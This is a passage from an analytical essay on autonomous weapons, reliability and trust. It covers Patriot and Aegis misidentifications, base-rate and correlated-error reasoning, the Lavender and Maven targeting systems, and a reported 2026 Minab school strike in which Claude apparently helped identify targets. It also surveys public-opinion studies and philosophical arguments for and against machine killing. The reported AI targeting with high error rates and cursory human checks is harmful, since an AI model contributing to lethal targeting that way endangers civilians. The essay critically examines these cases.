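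In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the army admitted that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. That would help only if they also had better information, since people readily defer to a machine's advice even when it is worthless. The board found that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, sometimes with only a weak link to its headquarters.

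### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, and Patriot crews shot down two of the aircraft. The crews and their software spared allied aircraft on more than 99.99% of sorties. That rate is less impressive than it sounds because they faced only nine enemy ballistic missiles, about one for every 4,500 friendly flights.

Suppose a system recognises every enemy missile and mistakes one in 1,000 friendly flights for a missile. Over those 30 days it would raise nine true alarms and 41 false ones, so 82% of its alarms would be false. If there had been as many enemy missiles as friendly flights, only about 0.1% of its alarms would have been false. The Defense Science Board thought the automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks, and in such an attack a crew would be right to trust nearly every alarm. The same trust was dangerous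 in Iraq because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles.

Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, argues that a weapon is reliable only relative to a particular task, environment and user. In his simplest example, a rifle that almost never jams in a laboratory will jam more often in a swamp, and more often still in a sandy desert. A trained marine who keeps sand out of the mechanism will have less trouble there than a novice. Some weapons are less reliable than others on average but more reliable in the one environment their designers had in mind.

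A weapon can also work exactly as its designers intended and still hit the wrong thing. Anti-radiation missiles generally lock on to the strongest radio source in their search area and can't tell military transmitters from civilian ones. If an officer fires one where both are present, it may destroy a civilian transmitter without malfunctioning. Wood calls this predictable misbehaviour and blames the officer's negligence. Filler imagines software that has learned in cities which behaviour is hostile and then flags ordinary behaviour in the countryside. A checkpoint gun that scored excellently in tests outside a city office might still shoot farmers carrying long-handled tools.

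Maven Smart System is a Palantir targeting platform that combines intelligence from many sources. According to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), Pentagon data published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in adverse conditions.

Those figures are too old to show how accurate Maven is now. They also don't compare people working with the system to people working without it, which is the comparison Wood thinks matters most. Analysts who use Maven to find candidates and then check each one carefully might do better than 84%, while analysts who accept whatever it suggests might do much worse. Testing the software alone wouldn't distinguish the two groups.

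### When every copy makes the same mistake

An average error rate also doesn't show whether mistakes happen separately or together. Suppose 100 guards and 100 automated guns each have a 5% chance of mistaking a harmless object for a weapon, and a photographer carrying the same new model of camera approaches each of them. If the guards' mistakes are independent, about five guards will shoot, and it is extremely unlikely that 20 will. But if the guns all run the same software and see the camera in similar conditions, either all 100 will shoot or none will.

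In correlated error, one fault repeats across every copy of a system, so the copies are useless for checking each other. If two guards err independently 5% of the time, both will be wrong in one case in 400. Two identical guns with the same error rate, given the same image, will both be wrong in one case in 20, as often as a single gun.

Faults can also spread between parts of a system. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes systems with so many shared connections that operators can't easily tell which part has failed. If the parts are also tightly coupled, so that a failure in one immediately affects the next, operators may have no time to step in.

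People make correlated errors too. Three other crew members on the Vincennes supported the false report that the airliner was descending, and the investigators weren't sure that the three had reached that conclusion independently. Once engineers find a fault in software, they can correct every copy, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers. But known faults can go unfixed. The Defense Science Board noted that the equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones had performed badly in many training exercises before 2003, and it was "puzzled" that this had never led to a robust fix.

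### People deciding in Kabul and Gaza

People, not a machine, chose the target of the 2021 Kabul drone strike that killed Zemari Ahmadi and nine others. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans, and the strike team feared another attack. They followed Ahmadi's white Toyota for about eight hours and mistook water containers for explosives. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, attributed the mistake to confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no crime or negligence.

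Rogers had less than four minutes, but the team in Kabul had most of a day, so lack of time can't be the whole explanation. The Kabul team had strong reasons to dread either mistake, since a bomber they missed might kill many people and a wrong strike would kill innocent ones. Yet they seem to have spent the day finding more reasons to believe what they already suspected. Nobody was punished afterwards, so any moral risk they ran had no official consequences.

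In Gaza, people reportedly approved targets that software had chosen. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in April 2024 that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, told him that the army had approved the system even though a sample check had found it wrong in about 10% of cases. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

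If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants even by the army's standard. Lavender reportedly confused militants with police officers, relatives and people who shared a militant's name. Checking that the target was male would have caught almost none of these mistakes.

The army denied the central claim. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists, that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders can't check either account. The officers' statements make the officers look bad, so they are somewhat more believable, but six people may not have known how the whole army worked.

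One officer who had used Lavender told the Guardian that everyone there had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The machine "did it coldly", the officer said, and that made it easier. This suggests that a system that feels nothing can make the people who approve its targets feel less too. Filler calls AI a "moral car wash" when it lets leaders treat violence as technically authorised instead of as their own act. The officer also trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier, and there is some reason for that, because grief can make people want revenge. But if Abraham's sources are right, the problem was that Lavender had a 10% error rate and its targets were barely checked.

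### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one American Tomahawk missile hit a primary school in the town of Minab. United Nations investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*).

Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Claude, Anthropic's language model, was part of the process, but accounts of its role differ. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but did not create targets directly.

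The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Just Security reports that by 2016 a fence separated it from the base, but the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it a military target. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the strike. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, says the people preparing the strike missed the analyst's note and the military's systems didn't share information with each other.

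The database gave the building's correct location but the wrong label, so better image recognition would not necessarily have saved the school. The mistake began with people and passed to every analyst and software system that relied on the label, making it a correlated error.

In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed the strike on people who had worked from old information. Six months later, Bloomberg reported on an unpublished Pentagon review that also cited excessive trust in AI, according to a summary in the newspaper Vedomosti (2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, as EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes. These accounts are compatible. People left a false label in place, the software may have passed it on as a recommendation, and people then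 trusted the recommendation. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a human made the final decision, though he was not describing a published inquiry's findings.

Whoever approved the strike was probably in far less danger than Rogers, and the building could not move. Critics at a hearing in Washington warned that AI may select targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). But commanders choose how fast to go. Spending five minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours of work, which ten analysts could finish in one long day. Satellite images showed playgrounds and brightly painted walls, and the school had its own website, so five minutes might well have been enough to identify it.

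Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and that American forces had acted recklessly. If they are right, the strike was careless in the full sense, even if everyone involved believed that the building was military. Human Rights Watch (2026) also rejected the idea of "a blameless mistake". Lawfare expected officials to call the strike some kind of tragic accident, much as they had described the Kabul strike.

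It is still unclear whether anyone will be held accountable for the school strike. An official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). More than 120 days later, the government had neither directly accepted blame nor released its findings. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The UN investigators wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, and in late October the Pentagon still had not published its inquiry.

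### What so few cases can establish

These cases don't show whether people or machines make fewer mistakes. The cases became public because many people died or allies shot each other. When an Aegis crew correctly identifies an airliner, or an analyst using Maven notices a school, there is usually no inquiry or news coverage. Excessive hesitation is even harder to count because it rarely leaves a record.

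Secrecy makes the reliability of these systems harder to judge. The Pentagon published only a summary of the Defense Science Board's Patriot report and classified the rest. A month into the war with Iran, Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) could not establish exactly how American forces were using Maven. Armies that want people to believe their systems are accurate could publish error rates for each setting, but they rarely do.

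Some people defend human control on the ground that a person who gives the order will bear its consequences. Even a few cases can show that this isn't always so, but it matters which consequences these defenders mean. Official findings show whether an army punished anyone, but not what Rogers or the team in Kabul felt afterwards. Any of them may have suffered for years without losing rank or pay.

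Supporters of the burden argument can reply that these armies failed to hold people responsible but could do better, whereas no reform would make a gun answerable. That is fair, but it compares the gun with soldiers in an army that investigates its mistakes openly and punishes carelessness. The man with the camera may instead meet a soldier who has 20 seconds to approve a recommendation and good reason to expect that nobody will ask about the decision later.

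## What the public and governments say they would accept

People who want to ban autonomous weapons often cite opinion polls, partly because the Martens Clause, found in the 1977 additions to the Geneva Conventions, rules out ways of fighting that offend the "dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about what the clause requires. Polls are more useful here if they show why people object. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion*, call an objection contingent if better technology could remove it, such as the worry that a gun will mistake cameras for weapons. A non-contingent objection, such as the belief that only humans should kill humans, would apply even to a gun that never made a mistake.

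Simple polls can't clearly separate moral objections from worries about reliability. Rosendorf and colleagues summarise Ipsos surveys in which about 61% of people across many countries opposed autonomous weapons. Of the opponents in 2020, 66% thought that letting machines decide to kill would cross a moral line, 53% thought the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42% worried about malfunctions. Many people evidently gave more than one reason, and the figures don't show how many would still object if the weapons never malfunctioned.

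Soldiers may object to fully autonomous weapons more than civilians do. Carpenter (2013), in *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*, found that military personnel, veterans and their families opposed them more strongly than the general public did, and that active-duty troops opposed them most. She later wrote in Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) that people who weren't sure also leaned towards caution. Riesen wants to spare young soldiers the burden of killing, but in 2013 those soldiers didn't seem eager for machines to take it from them. They may have had moral reasons, or just not have wanted to work near armed robots.

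### When the machine gets it right

If people object only because they expect machines to make bad decisions, they should stop objecting when the decision turns out well. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, tested this with 459 people from the United States and Canada. In their story, a drone over Baghdad spots a man who looks like a known terrorist, and either a colonel or a computer called CompNet decides to fire. Some participants read that the missile missed him and killed four children on their way to school. Others read that it killed him and slightly injured a few people nearby. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for the colonel or the computer to make the decision.

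The colonel averaged 3.53 and CompNet 1.90. Both scored higher when the strike succeeded, but success didn't significantly narrow the gap between them. The descriptions may have prejudiced participants, since Bigman and Gray had called CompNet "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and credited the colonel with plenty of it. But when Bigman and Gray repeated the failed-strike scenario with new participants and left those descriptions out, the colonel still scored 2.77 and CompNet 1.65.

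Participants also rated each decider's ability to think and to feel things like pain and fear. CompNet scored 1.10 out of 5 for feeling. Low ratings for thinking and feeling together statistically accounted for most of the gap in acceptability. Many people may therefore believe something like the second premise of the burden argument.

This correlation can't show that the missing feelings caused the objection, and a more direct test gave little support for the idea. Bigman and Gray told 240 people about a computer that would decide whether an injured child should have a risky operation. For half of them, the computer spoke in an expressive voice and described its emotions. These people rated its capacity to feel somewhat higher than the others did (1.95 versus 1.14), but they found it hardly more acceptable for the computer to decide (2.43 versus 2.29, a difference that could easily be chance).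 Bigman and Gray suspect that a machine with feelings unnerves people, which would cancel out any benefit. The rating of 1.95 suggests that most listeners didn't believe the computer felt very much.

Accuracy had a larger effect, but only when people could compare a doctor and a computer side by side. Bigman and Gray asked 201 people to choose between the two. Of those told that both had a 75% success rate, 7% chose the computer. The share was 72% among the rest, who were told that the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%. Bigman and Gray then asked a different group to rate either the doctor or the computer alone, after telling them that the average doctor succeeds 75% of the time. A 95% success rate made no significant difference to these ratings, and people still rated the computer below the doctor.

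This suggests that people in different positions may respond differently to the same weapon. An army choosing between soldiers and a gun for its checkpoint can compare the figures for both, while the man with the camera encounters only the gun.

### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

The political scientist Michael Horowitz was among the first to test whether opposition to autonomous weapons depends on the circumstances. According to Rosendorf and colleagues, he found in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) that Americans' opposition weakened substantially when the weapons were more useful militarily than the alternatives. But a militarily useful weapon isn't necessarily accurate, since it can win battles and still kill many civilians.

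In June 2022, Rosendorf and colleagues asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. The commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village and can send either a drone flown remotely by a pilot or one that picks its own targets. The researchers varied the information they gave about the drones' accuracy. When given no information about errors, only 7% of participants preferred the autonomous drone. A separate group of 300 people guessed that the risk of hitting the wrong people was about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one.

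Other participants read figures from earlier operations. If the two drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, the odds that someone would choose the autonomous one doubled, which works out at roughly 13% support, up from 7%. If the piloted drone was slightly more likely to make that mistake, the odds rose another tenfold, to about 60% support. If it was much more likely to do so, support was only a little higher, at about two thirds.

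The group that read about equal risks is the most informative, because they had no reason to prefer either drone for its accuracy. Nearly nine in ten still chose the human pilot. Some may not have believed the figures, but many probably objected to the autonomous drone for reasons that didn't depend on errors. The objection seems to have been weak for most people, since a small difference in civilian risk outweighed it. But about a third chose the pilot even when this put civilians in much more danger.

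The majority who switched had to choose one of two drones, so their choice doesn't show that they had given up their principles or that they trusted the autonomous drone. Someone can think it wrong to let a machine kill and still think it worse to kill more civilians.

Most people who preferred the pilot explained that they doubted a computer could tell civilians from insurgents. A few came closer to the burden argument. One wrote, "Humans have compassion, computers don't," and another said that a computer wouldn't care who its target was. Hardly anyone mentioned dignity. In a further survey of 1,037 Americans, 71% saw no difference in dignity between being killed by the piloted drone and by the computer-controlled one, although 41% thought it less ethical for a computer to do the killing.

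### Opposition on principle in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a newer survey that covers more of the world. Its 9,000 participants, questioned in January 2026 in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries, rated six military uses of AI from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention.

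That last system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. Opposition was much milder than in the Ipsos polls, but this doesn't show that people have got used to the idea, as Simpson and Müller predicted they would. Ipsos asked about autonomous weapons in general, while Jungherr and colleagues described a defensive system, which people may find easier to accept than an offensive one.

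The survey measured principled opposition separately, by asking whether people agreed, for example, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who agreed were less favourable to the fully autonomous system, but no less favourable to military AI in general. Whether someone thought AI was good for society predicted their view of the autonomous system about four times as strongly as principled opposition did.

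These statements may not isolate principled objections as well as Jungherr and colleagues hope. A person may agree that machines should never decide about life and death because they think killing ought to weigh on someone, or because they think machines make too many mistakes. To find out which, a researcher would have to describe a machine that makes no mistakes and ask again.

### Whom people blame

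In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) turned Sparrow's example of an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers into an experiment with 103 Americans, 87 Japanese and 117 Germans. A general sends the aircraft to attack a factory, but its pilot bombs the soldiers instead. Half the participants read that the pilot was a man called Woods, and the rest read that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

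People thought the bombing equally wrong in both cases, but they divided responsibility for it differently. They held EMEX2 less morally responsible than Woods, though Americans and Germans still placed it clearly above the middle of the scale. Sparrow had supposed that people usually baulk at blaming a machine, but these respondents were willing to do so. In all three countries, they blamed the general more for sending EMEX2 than for sending Woods. The average for the general and the pilot together was about the same in both cases.

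Kneer and Christen warn that people partly excuse commanders who work with machines. Their results fit this only if the general who sent the robot is compared with a human pilot who dropped the bomb himself. The general got less blame than that pilot, but more than a general who sent a human pilot. So the participants shifted some of the blame a human pilot would have received to the commander, much as Schieman thinks they should, and left the rest with the machine, which no court can punish.

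Holton's account ties trust to a readiness to feel betrayed, and these participants seem ready to blame a robot in a similar way. But his account requires the resentment to be fitting, and an experiment can show only that people feel it. Asking participants to rate the robot's responsibility on a scale may also have suggested to them that it had some.

People can care about blame without basing their choice of weapon on it. Rosendorf and colleagues told some participants that officers would be held responsible for any unlawful killing, and this didn't increase support for the autonomous drone. In their later survey, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by that drone, but they were no less likely than other respondents to choose it.

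### Whose trust the surveys measure

None of this shows who deserves trust. Even if every American preferred the autonomous drone, that wouldn't settle whether the drone was trustworthy or only reliable. Surveys are more relevant to Simpson's prediction that an army of robots would fail to win the trust of the civilians around it, because whether he is right depends partly on how civilians would react.

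Researchers have mostly asked the wrong people for this purpose. The drone experiment is about a village in Nigeria, but all the participants were American. They chose how a commander should attack, not whether to tell a patrol where a bomb was buried. Jungherr and colleagues included people in Taiwan and Finland, which both have a threatening neighbour, but nobody in an active conflict zone such as Ukraine. People there might welcome any weapon that keeps the enemy away, or they might be warier because they know best what happens when a weapon picks the wrong target.

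*Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange, 2025) reports a survey of 157 people who grew up across 25 African countries and who worked with AI or studied it. When asked what trust meant to them, many mentioned reliability, but they often combined it with honesty, good intentions and concern for other people's needs. One described trust as "being able to turn my back to someone holding a weapon", and another called it a two-way relation. These answers are closer to what Baier calls good will than to a low error rate, so her distinction between trust and reliance doesn't seem to be peculiar to Western philosophers.

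Amugongo and colleagues compare these answers with Cornelius Ewuoso's account of trust in African thought that sees people as bound up with their communities. On this view, the person who trusts must believe that the other will try to act in their interest, but needn't be certain of the other's ability. Trust also makes the trusted person as vulnerable as the one who trusts. This is closer to the burden argument than most of the Western accounts are, because a gun with nothing to lose could not be vulnerable in return.

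The respondents themselves were less strict. Many of their definitions allowed for trusting a machine as well as a person, and 119 of the 157 agreed that AI would benefit everyone in society. Of the 111 who lived in Africa, 76 trusted AI in medical settings such as a local doctor's practice, compared with 16 of the 46 who had moved abroad. Amugongo and colleagues suggest that those in Africa may have been thinking of a doctor they knew. If so, their trust in the AI may have come from trust in the person using it, as we would expect from Song's account.

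The survey is only a rough check on the Western samples. Amugongo and colleagues recruited most respondents through two workshops on trust and AI, asked their questions in English, and didn't ask about weapons. Nine in ten respondents had a university degree. A villager who has to decide whether to approach a robot patrol might answer differently.

### What governments agreed in Geneva

Governments discussed autonomous weapons at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva in November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement that year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one, according to Jurist.

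The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. On 21 November the conference settled for a weaker mandate. A group of government experts will draft an agreement in 2027 and 2028, and only afterwards will states decide whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) saw it as two more years of delay.

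The vote counts show little about why governments object. Most participants thought the laws of war were not written for automated targeting, but they could have thought so either because machines make mistakes or because no machine should decide to kill. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to preserve "meaningful human control", which is just as ambiguous, because a human supervisor might be there to catch errors or to bear responsibility for each death. The states that resisted a treaty also had other interests, since Russia and the United States are both developing such weapons.

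The experts who draft the rules will have to face this question. If the problem is unreliability, an agreement could set a standard of accuracy and allow any weapon that meets it, but if killing by machine is wrong in itself, the agreement should forbid it however good the machines become. Rosendorf and colleagues think that a ban defended only on grounds of accuracy would lose public support once machines outperformed people, so they advise campaigners to use both arguments.

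The same question applies to companies that limit what armies may do with their AI. Jungherr and colleagues note that the Pentagon and Anthropic argued publicly in 2026 over restrictions the company wanted to place on military uses of its systems. A company might impose such restrictions because it doubts its models' reliability, in which case it should be willing to lift them once the models pass hard enough tests. If it instead thinks a person must decide on each killing, it should keep them whatever the tests show.

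## Whether greater accuracy could make up for the loss

The fourth premise of the burden argument is that accuracy does not make up for a machine's lack of trustworthiness. A company that would lift its restrictions once its models passed the tests rejects this premise. People who agree that the checkpoint gun is reliable but not trustworthy can still disagree about whether an army may use it.

On one view, letting something untrustworthy decide whom to kill is bad, but saving enough lives outweighs this. On the absolute view, an army may never do it, however many lives it would save. On the threshold view, an army normally may not do it, but may if refusing would lead to too many deaths. Many people take this view of torture. They would not torture one person to save two others, but they might do it to save a city.

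Heller comes close to the cost view, but gives the loss almost no weight. Heyns sometimes wrote as if he held the absolute view. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser concede that saving enough civilians might override their objection, which fits either the cost view or the threshold view.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that in one year 1,000 people ignore the order to stop at the checkpoint. Of these, 900 are harmless and 100 are attackers. Each attacker who gets through kills two people. All the figures in this example are invented.

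| | Soldiers | Gun |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless people shot | 45 (5% of 900) | 18 (2% of 900) |
| Attackers not stopped | 10 (10% of 100) | 5 (5% of 100) |
| People killed by those attackers | 20 | 10 |
| Innocent deaths in total | 65 | 28 |

The gun saves 37 lives a year. A perfect gun would save 65.

Someone who holds the cost view has to say how bad it is for a machine to kill. Suppose she thinks each killing by the gun adds a wrong one tenth as bad as an innocent death. She counts the attackers too, because nobody bears the burden of deciding to kill them either. The gun kills 18 harmless people and 95 attackers, so the added wrong is as bad as 11.3 deaths. Since the gun saves 37 lives, she would use it. She would change her mind only if she thought each killing by machine added a wrong at least about a third as bad as an innocent death.

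Her verdict also depends on the gun working as well on the road as it did in tests, and armies rarely publish the figures needed to check this. If it shot 4.6% of harmless people instead of 2%, its advantage would shrink to about 14 lives, and the added wrong would cancel it out.

Suppose someone who holds the threshold view sets the threshold at 50 lives a year. She would send the soldiers, because the gun would save only 37 more people. If engineers improved the gun until it shot only 1% of harmless people and missed only 3% of attackers, 15 innocent people would die, 50 fewer than with the soldiers, so she would switch to the gun. Someone who holds the absolute view would refuse even a gun that never made a mistake.

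The choice of 50 rather than 49 as the threshold is hard to justify, but deciding what to count is a more serious problem. If the army has ten such checkpoints, the guns would save 370 lives in total. Someone who decides about each checkpoint separately will refuse all ten guns, while someone who decides for the whole army will accept them all, although the guns would save the same number of lives in either case. She could use a proportion instead, and require the gun to prevent three quarters of the deaths. But then she would accept a gun that saved three lives out of four and refuse one that saved 700 out of 1,000. The cost view avoids this problem because the cost and the number of lives saved grow together.

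The absolute view avoids it too, but has trouble explaining whom the prohibition protects. A ban on torture protects people who would otherwise be tortured. A ban on the gun is supposed to protect people who approach the checkpoint, yet it raises a harmless person's chance of being shot from 2% to 5%. Of the 37 people the gun would save, 27 are harmless people whom the soldiers would have shot. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that some people might accept a higher risk of death at human hands to avoid a lower risk of death by robot, just as some shoppers would rather pay a higher price than a lower one that includes tax. Others would presumably prefer the lower risk, but the absolute view doesn't let them waive the protection.

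### Riesen's reversal

On all three views, the gun's lack of any stake in the decision is a loss, but Riesen considers it a gain. He starts from Strawser's principle against exposing soldiers to unnecessary lethal risk, which Strawser used in 2010 to defend remotely piloted drones. Under this principle, a state fighting a just war ought to replace crewed aircraft with drones if it can do so without losing much capability, just as earlier armies were right to give their soldiers spears, guns and tanks.

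Strawser did not think the principle justified autonomous weapons, because he thought the objections to them were strong enough to override it. "You need to have a human agent involved who’s morally responsible," he said in UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones*. Autonomous weapons would also reduce soldiers' risk of death little compared with drones, since a drone pilot in Nevada is already about as safe as a soldier can be.

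This is why Riesen extends the principle to moral and psychological risk. A pilot in Nevada can still kill the wrong person, be to blame for it and suffer for years. If a machine makes the decision, fewer pilots face that danger. He argues that the machine therefore only has to match the average performance of human-controlled weapons in obeying the laws of war, because the benefit to soldiers is enough to justify using it. In the example, a gun with exactly the soldiers' error rates would save nobody, but Riesen would still have a reason to prefer it.

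*The Moral Case for the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the longer article behind his blog post, calls the obligation prima facie, meaning that other reasons might outweigh it. He concludes that states should not ban these weapons now, and that anyone who wants a ban has to show why the objections are stronger than the soldiers' interest in avoiding harm.

### Whether blame is better shared

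Riesen supports the extension with an imagined drone strike. A leading terrorist is in a house with two other important targets and three civilians. None of the targets is known to be an active threat, no ground attack is possible, and the military will lose track of them if they leave. Either one senior commander can decide whether to strike, or a panel of four military ethicists, three civilians and four commanders can hold a blind vote. The panel and the commander are equally likely to decide correctly.

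Riesen prefers the panel because, if the strike is wrong, the blame and distress will fall on several people instead of one. One objection is that the total blame is the same. He replies that it is worse for one person to feel 100 units of pain than for 100 people to feel one unit each, because pain becomes disproportionately worse as it gets more intense. He proposes that culpability works the same way, so that its badness grows faster than the amount each person bears, but only in proportion to the number of people who bear it.

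Suppose the badness of blame is the square of its amount. If the commander bears one unit, the badness is 1. If six panel members vote for the strike and share the unit equally, each bears a sixth. The badness of each share is 1/36 and the total is 1/6, so the panel is better with these numbers.

But the calculation assumes that people who act together divide the blame among themselves. If six people plan a murder together, each of them is guilty of the whole murder. If each panel member is as much to blame as the commander would have been, the total badness is 6, which is six times the commander's. Under the square rule, the panel is better only if each of the six bears less than about 41% of the commander's blame. Schieman's account of Steven Green's crimes makes this doubtful, since Schieman thinks the guilt of Green's officers did not reduce Green's own.

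The premise that sharing blame makes a wrong less bad also implies that a commander who had decided on an unjustified strike could make it less bad by persuading ten colleagues to approve it. Most people would say instead that she had corrupted her colleagues.

The analogy with pain seems to fit distress better than culpability. Intense pain is bad for people because of how it feels, and guilt may well become disproportionately harder to live with as it grows. But a soldier can be culpable without feeling guilty. Replying to a reader, Riesen calls it a "hunch" that sharing responsibility protects people from lasting distress. If that hunch is right, armies have a good reason to support people who make grave decisions, and perhaps to let them decide together. It doesn't follow that armies should reduce anyone's culpability, which people can also avoid by taking enough care.

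Riesen thinks spreading responsibility cannot make a machine careless, but the machine's behaviour depends on engineers, testers and the officer who chooses where to put it, and they may take less care if they share the blame. An engineer who will bear a thousandth of the blame may not stay late to find out whether the gun recognises deaf people. American law, as Riesen understands it, also shields defence contractors from liability when their products fail. He thinks this would have to change, so the transfer of responsibility he welcomes depends on a reform that governments might never make.

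### The case on behalf of veterans

Thomas Simmons, a law professor, makes a similar argument for veterans in *Killer Robots; An Apologia* (2016). He uses Lieutenant Dan, the wounded Vietnam veteran in the film *Forrest Gump*, to represent people whom the debate has ignored. He asks readers to compare a million tiny armed drones that fly themselves with a million that people pilot from a safe distance. If both fleets kill the same people, the main difference is that the pilots have to live with what they did.

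Simmons accepts that whoever orders the attack may still develop post-traumatic stress disorder, but expects fewer and milder cases. He also calls the hope of peace a poor rationale for making soldiers suffer more, in answer to the worry that sparing them would make war too easy. In a 1967 episode of *Star Trek*, two planets have fought a war by computer for centuries, and Captain Kirk brings back the horrors of ordinary war to give them a reason to make peace. Simmons thinks Kirk might just as easily have made the war bigger.

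The comparison shows that distress has no value if it changes nothing else, at least for anyone who judges weapons by the suffering they cause. But it assumes that the two fleets kill the same people, and critics doubt this because a million pilots might include some who refused to fire. Simmons also argues on veterans' behalf without showing that they want what he proposes, and Carpenter's survey gives some reason to doubt that they do. Some veterans may value being answerable for their own decisions even though it harms them. Simmons himself quotes a Vietnam veteran who insisted that he had not been "an animal or some kind of killing machine".

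### How reliable a weapon has to be

A gun that only matched the soldiers would not satisfy Simpson and Müller, although Riesen draws on their account of responsibility. They use the engineering idea of a tolerance level, which is how reliable a system is required to be. A bridge might have to stand for 100 years, in temperatures from −20°C to 50°C, under vehicles of up to five tons. Setting the level is partly a moral decision, because someone has to weigh the expense of a stronger bridge against the people who might die if it fell.

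The level also helps settle who is to blame when the bridge collapses. A driver who takes a seven-ton lorry across it is at fault, and so is a builder who put too much sand in the concrete. But nobody is to blame if a once-in-300-years flood sweeps the bridge away and the money needed to make it withstand such floods could have done more good elsewhere.

For weapons, regulators would set the level, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapon only in the conditions it was designed for. Simpson and Müller accept that if everyone did this and the gun still shot the man with the camera, there might be nobody to blame. Riesen cites them to support his claim that there is no responsibility gap, but they say plainly that there can be a gap in blame. They think someone may still owe compensation, just as the maker of a useful malaria drug may owe it to the few patients who hallucinate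 because of the drug.

Simpson and Müller explain how such a death could be permissible with Judith Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating it. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five workers towards one infringes that worker's right not to be killed, but doesn't violate it if diverting the trolley was permissible. The distinction also clarifies the threshold view. Even when the gun saves enough lives, the people it shoots by mistake keep their rights, and the army still owes their families something.

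The strongest reason to demand a gun that never makes such mistakes is that it would be unfair for an army to keep its own soldiers safe by sending a gun that puts civilians at risk without their agreement. Simpson and Müller compare this to a version of *The Wind in the Willows* in which only Toads have cars. The Moles and Badgers don't benefit from the driving but could be run over, so whenever a car hits one of them, someone, usually a Toad, is to blame.

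Simpson and Müller answer that civilians do benefit if the gun endangers them less than soldiers would. They adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, and 20 people die. Another nearly eliminates the risk for 19 million people but makes it five times as high for the other million. Only 11 people die, but that million can reasonably object that the government has endangered them for everyone else's sake. A third policy removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest. Ten people die, and nobody is worse off, although the gains are unequal.

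Simpson and Müller think a good enough autonomous weapon resembles the third policy, because it removes all risk to the army's soldiers and reduces the risk to civilians. They therefore require that such a weapon endanger civilians less than soldiers would and keep that risk as low as technology allows. The gun in the invented example meets the first condition, because it shoots 18 harmless people instead of 45. It meets the second only if engineers could not have built a safer one.

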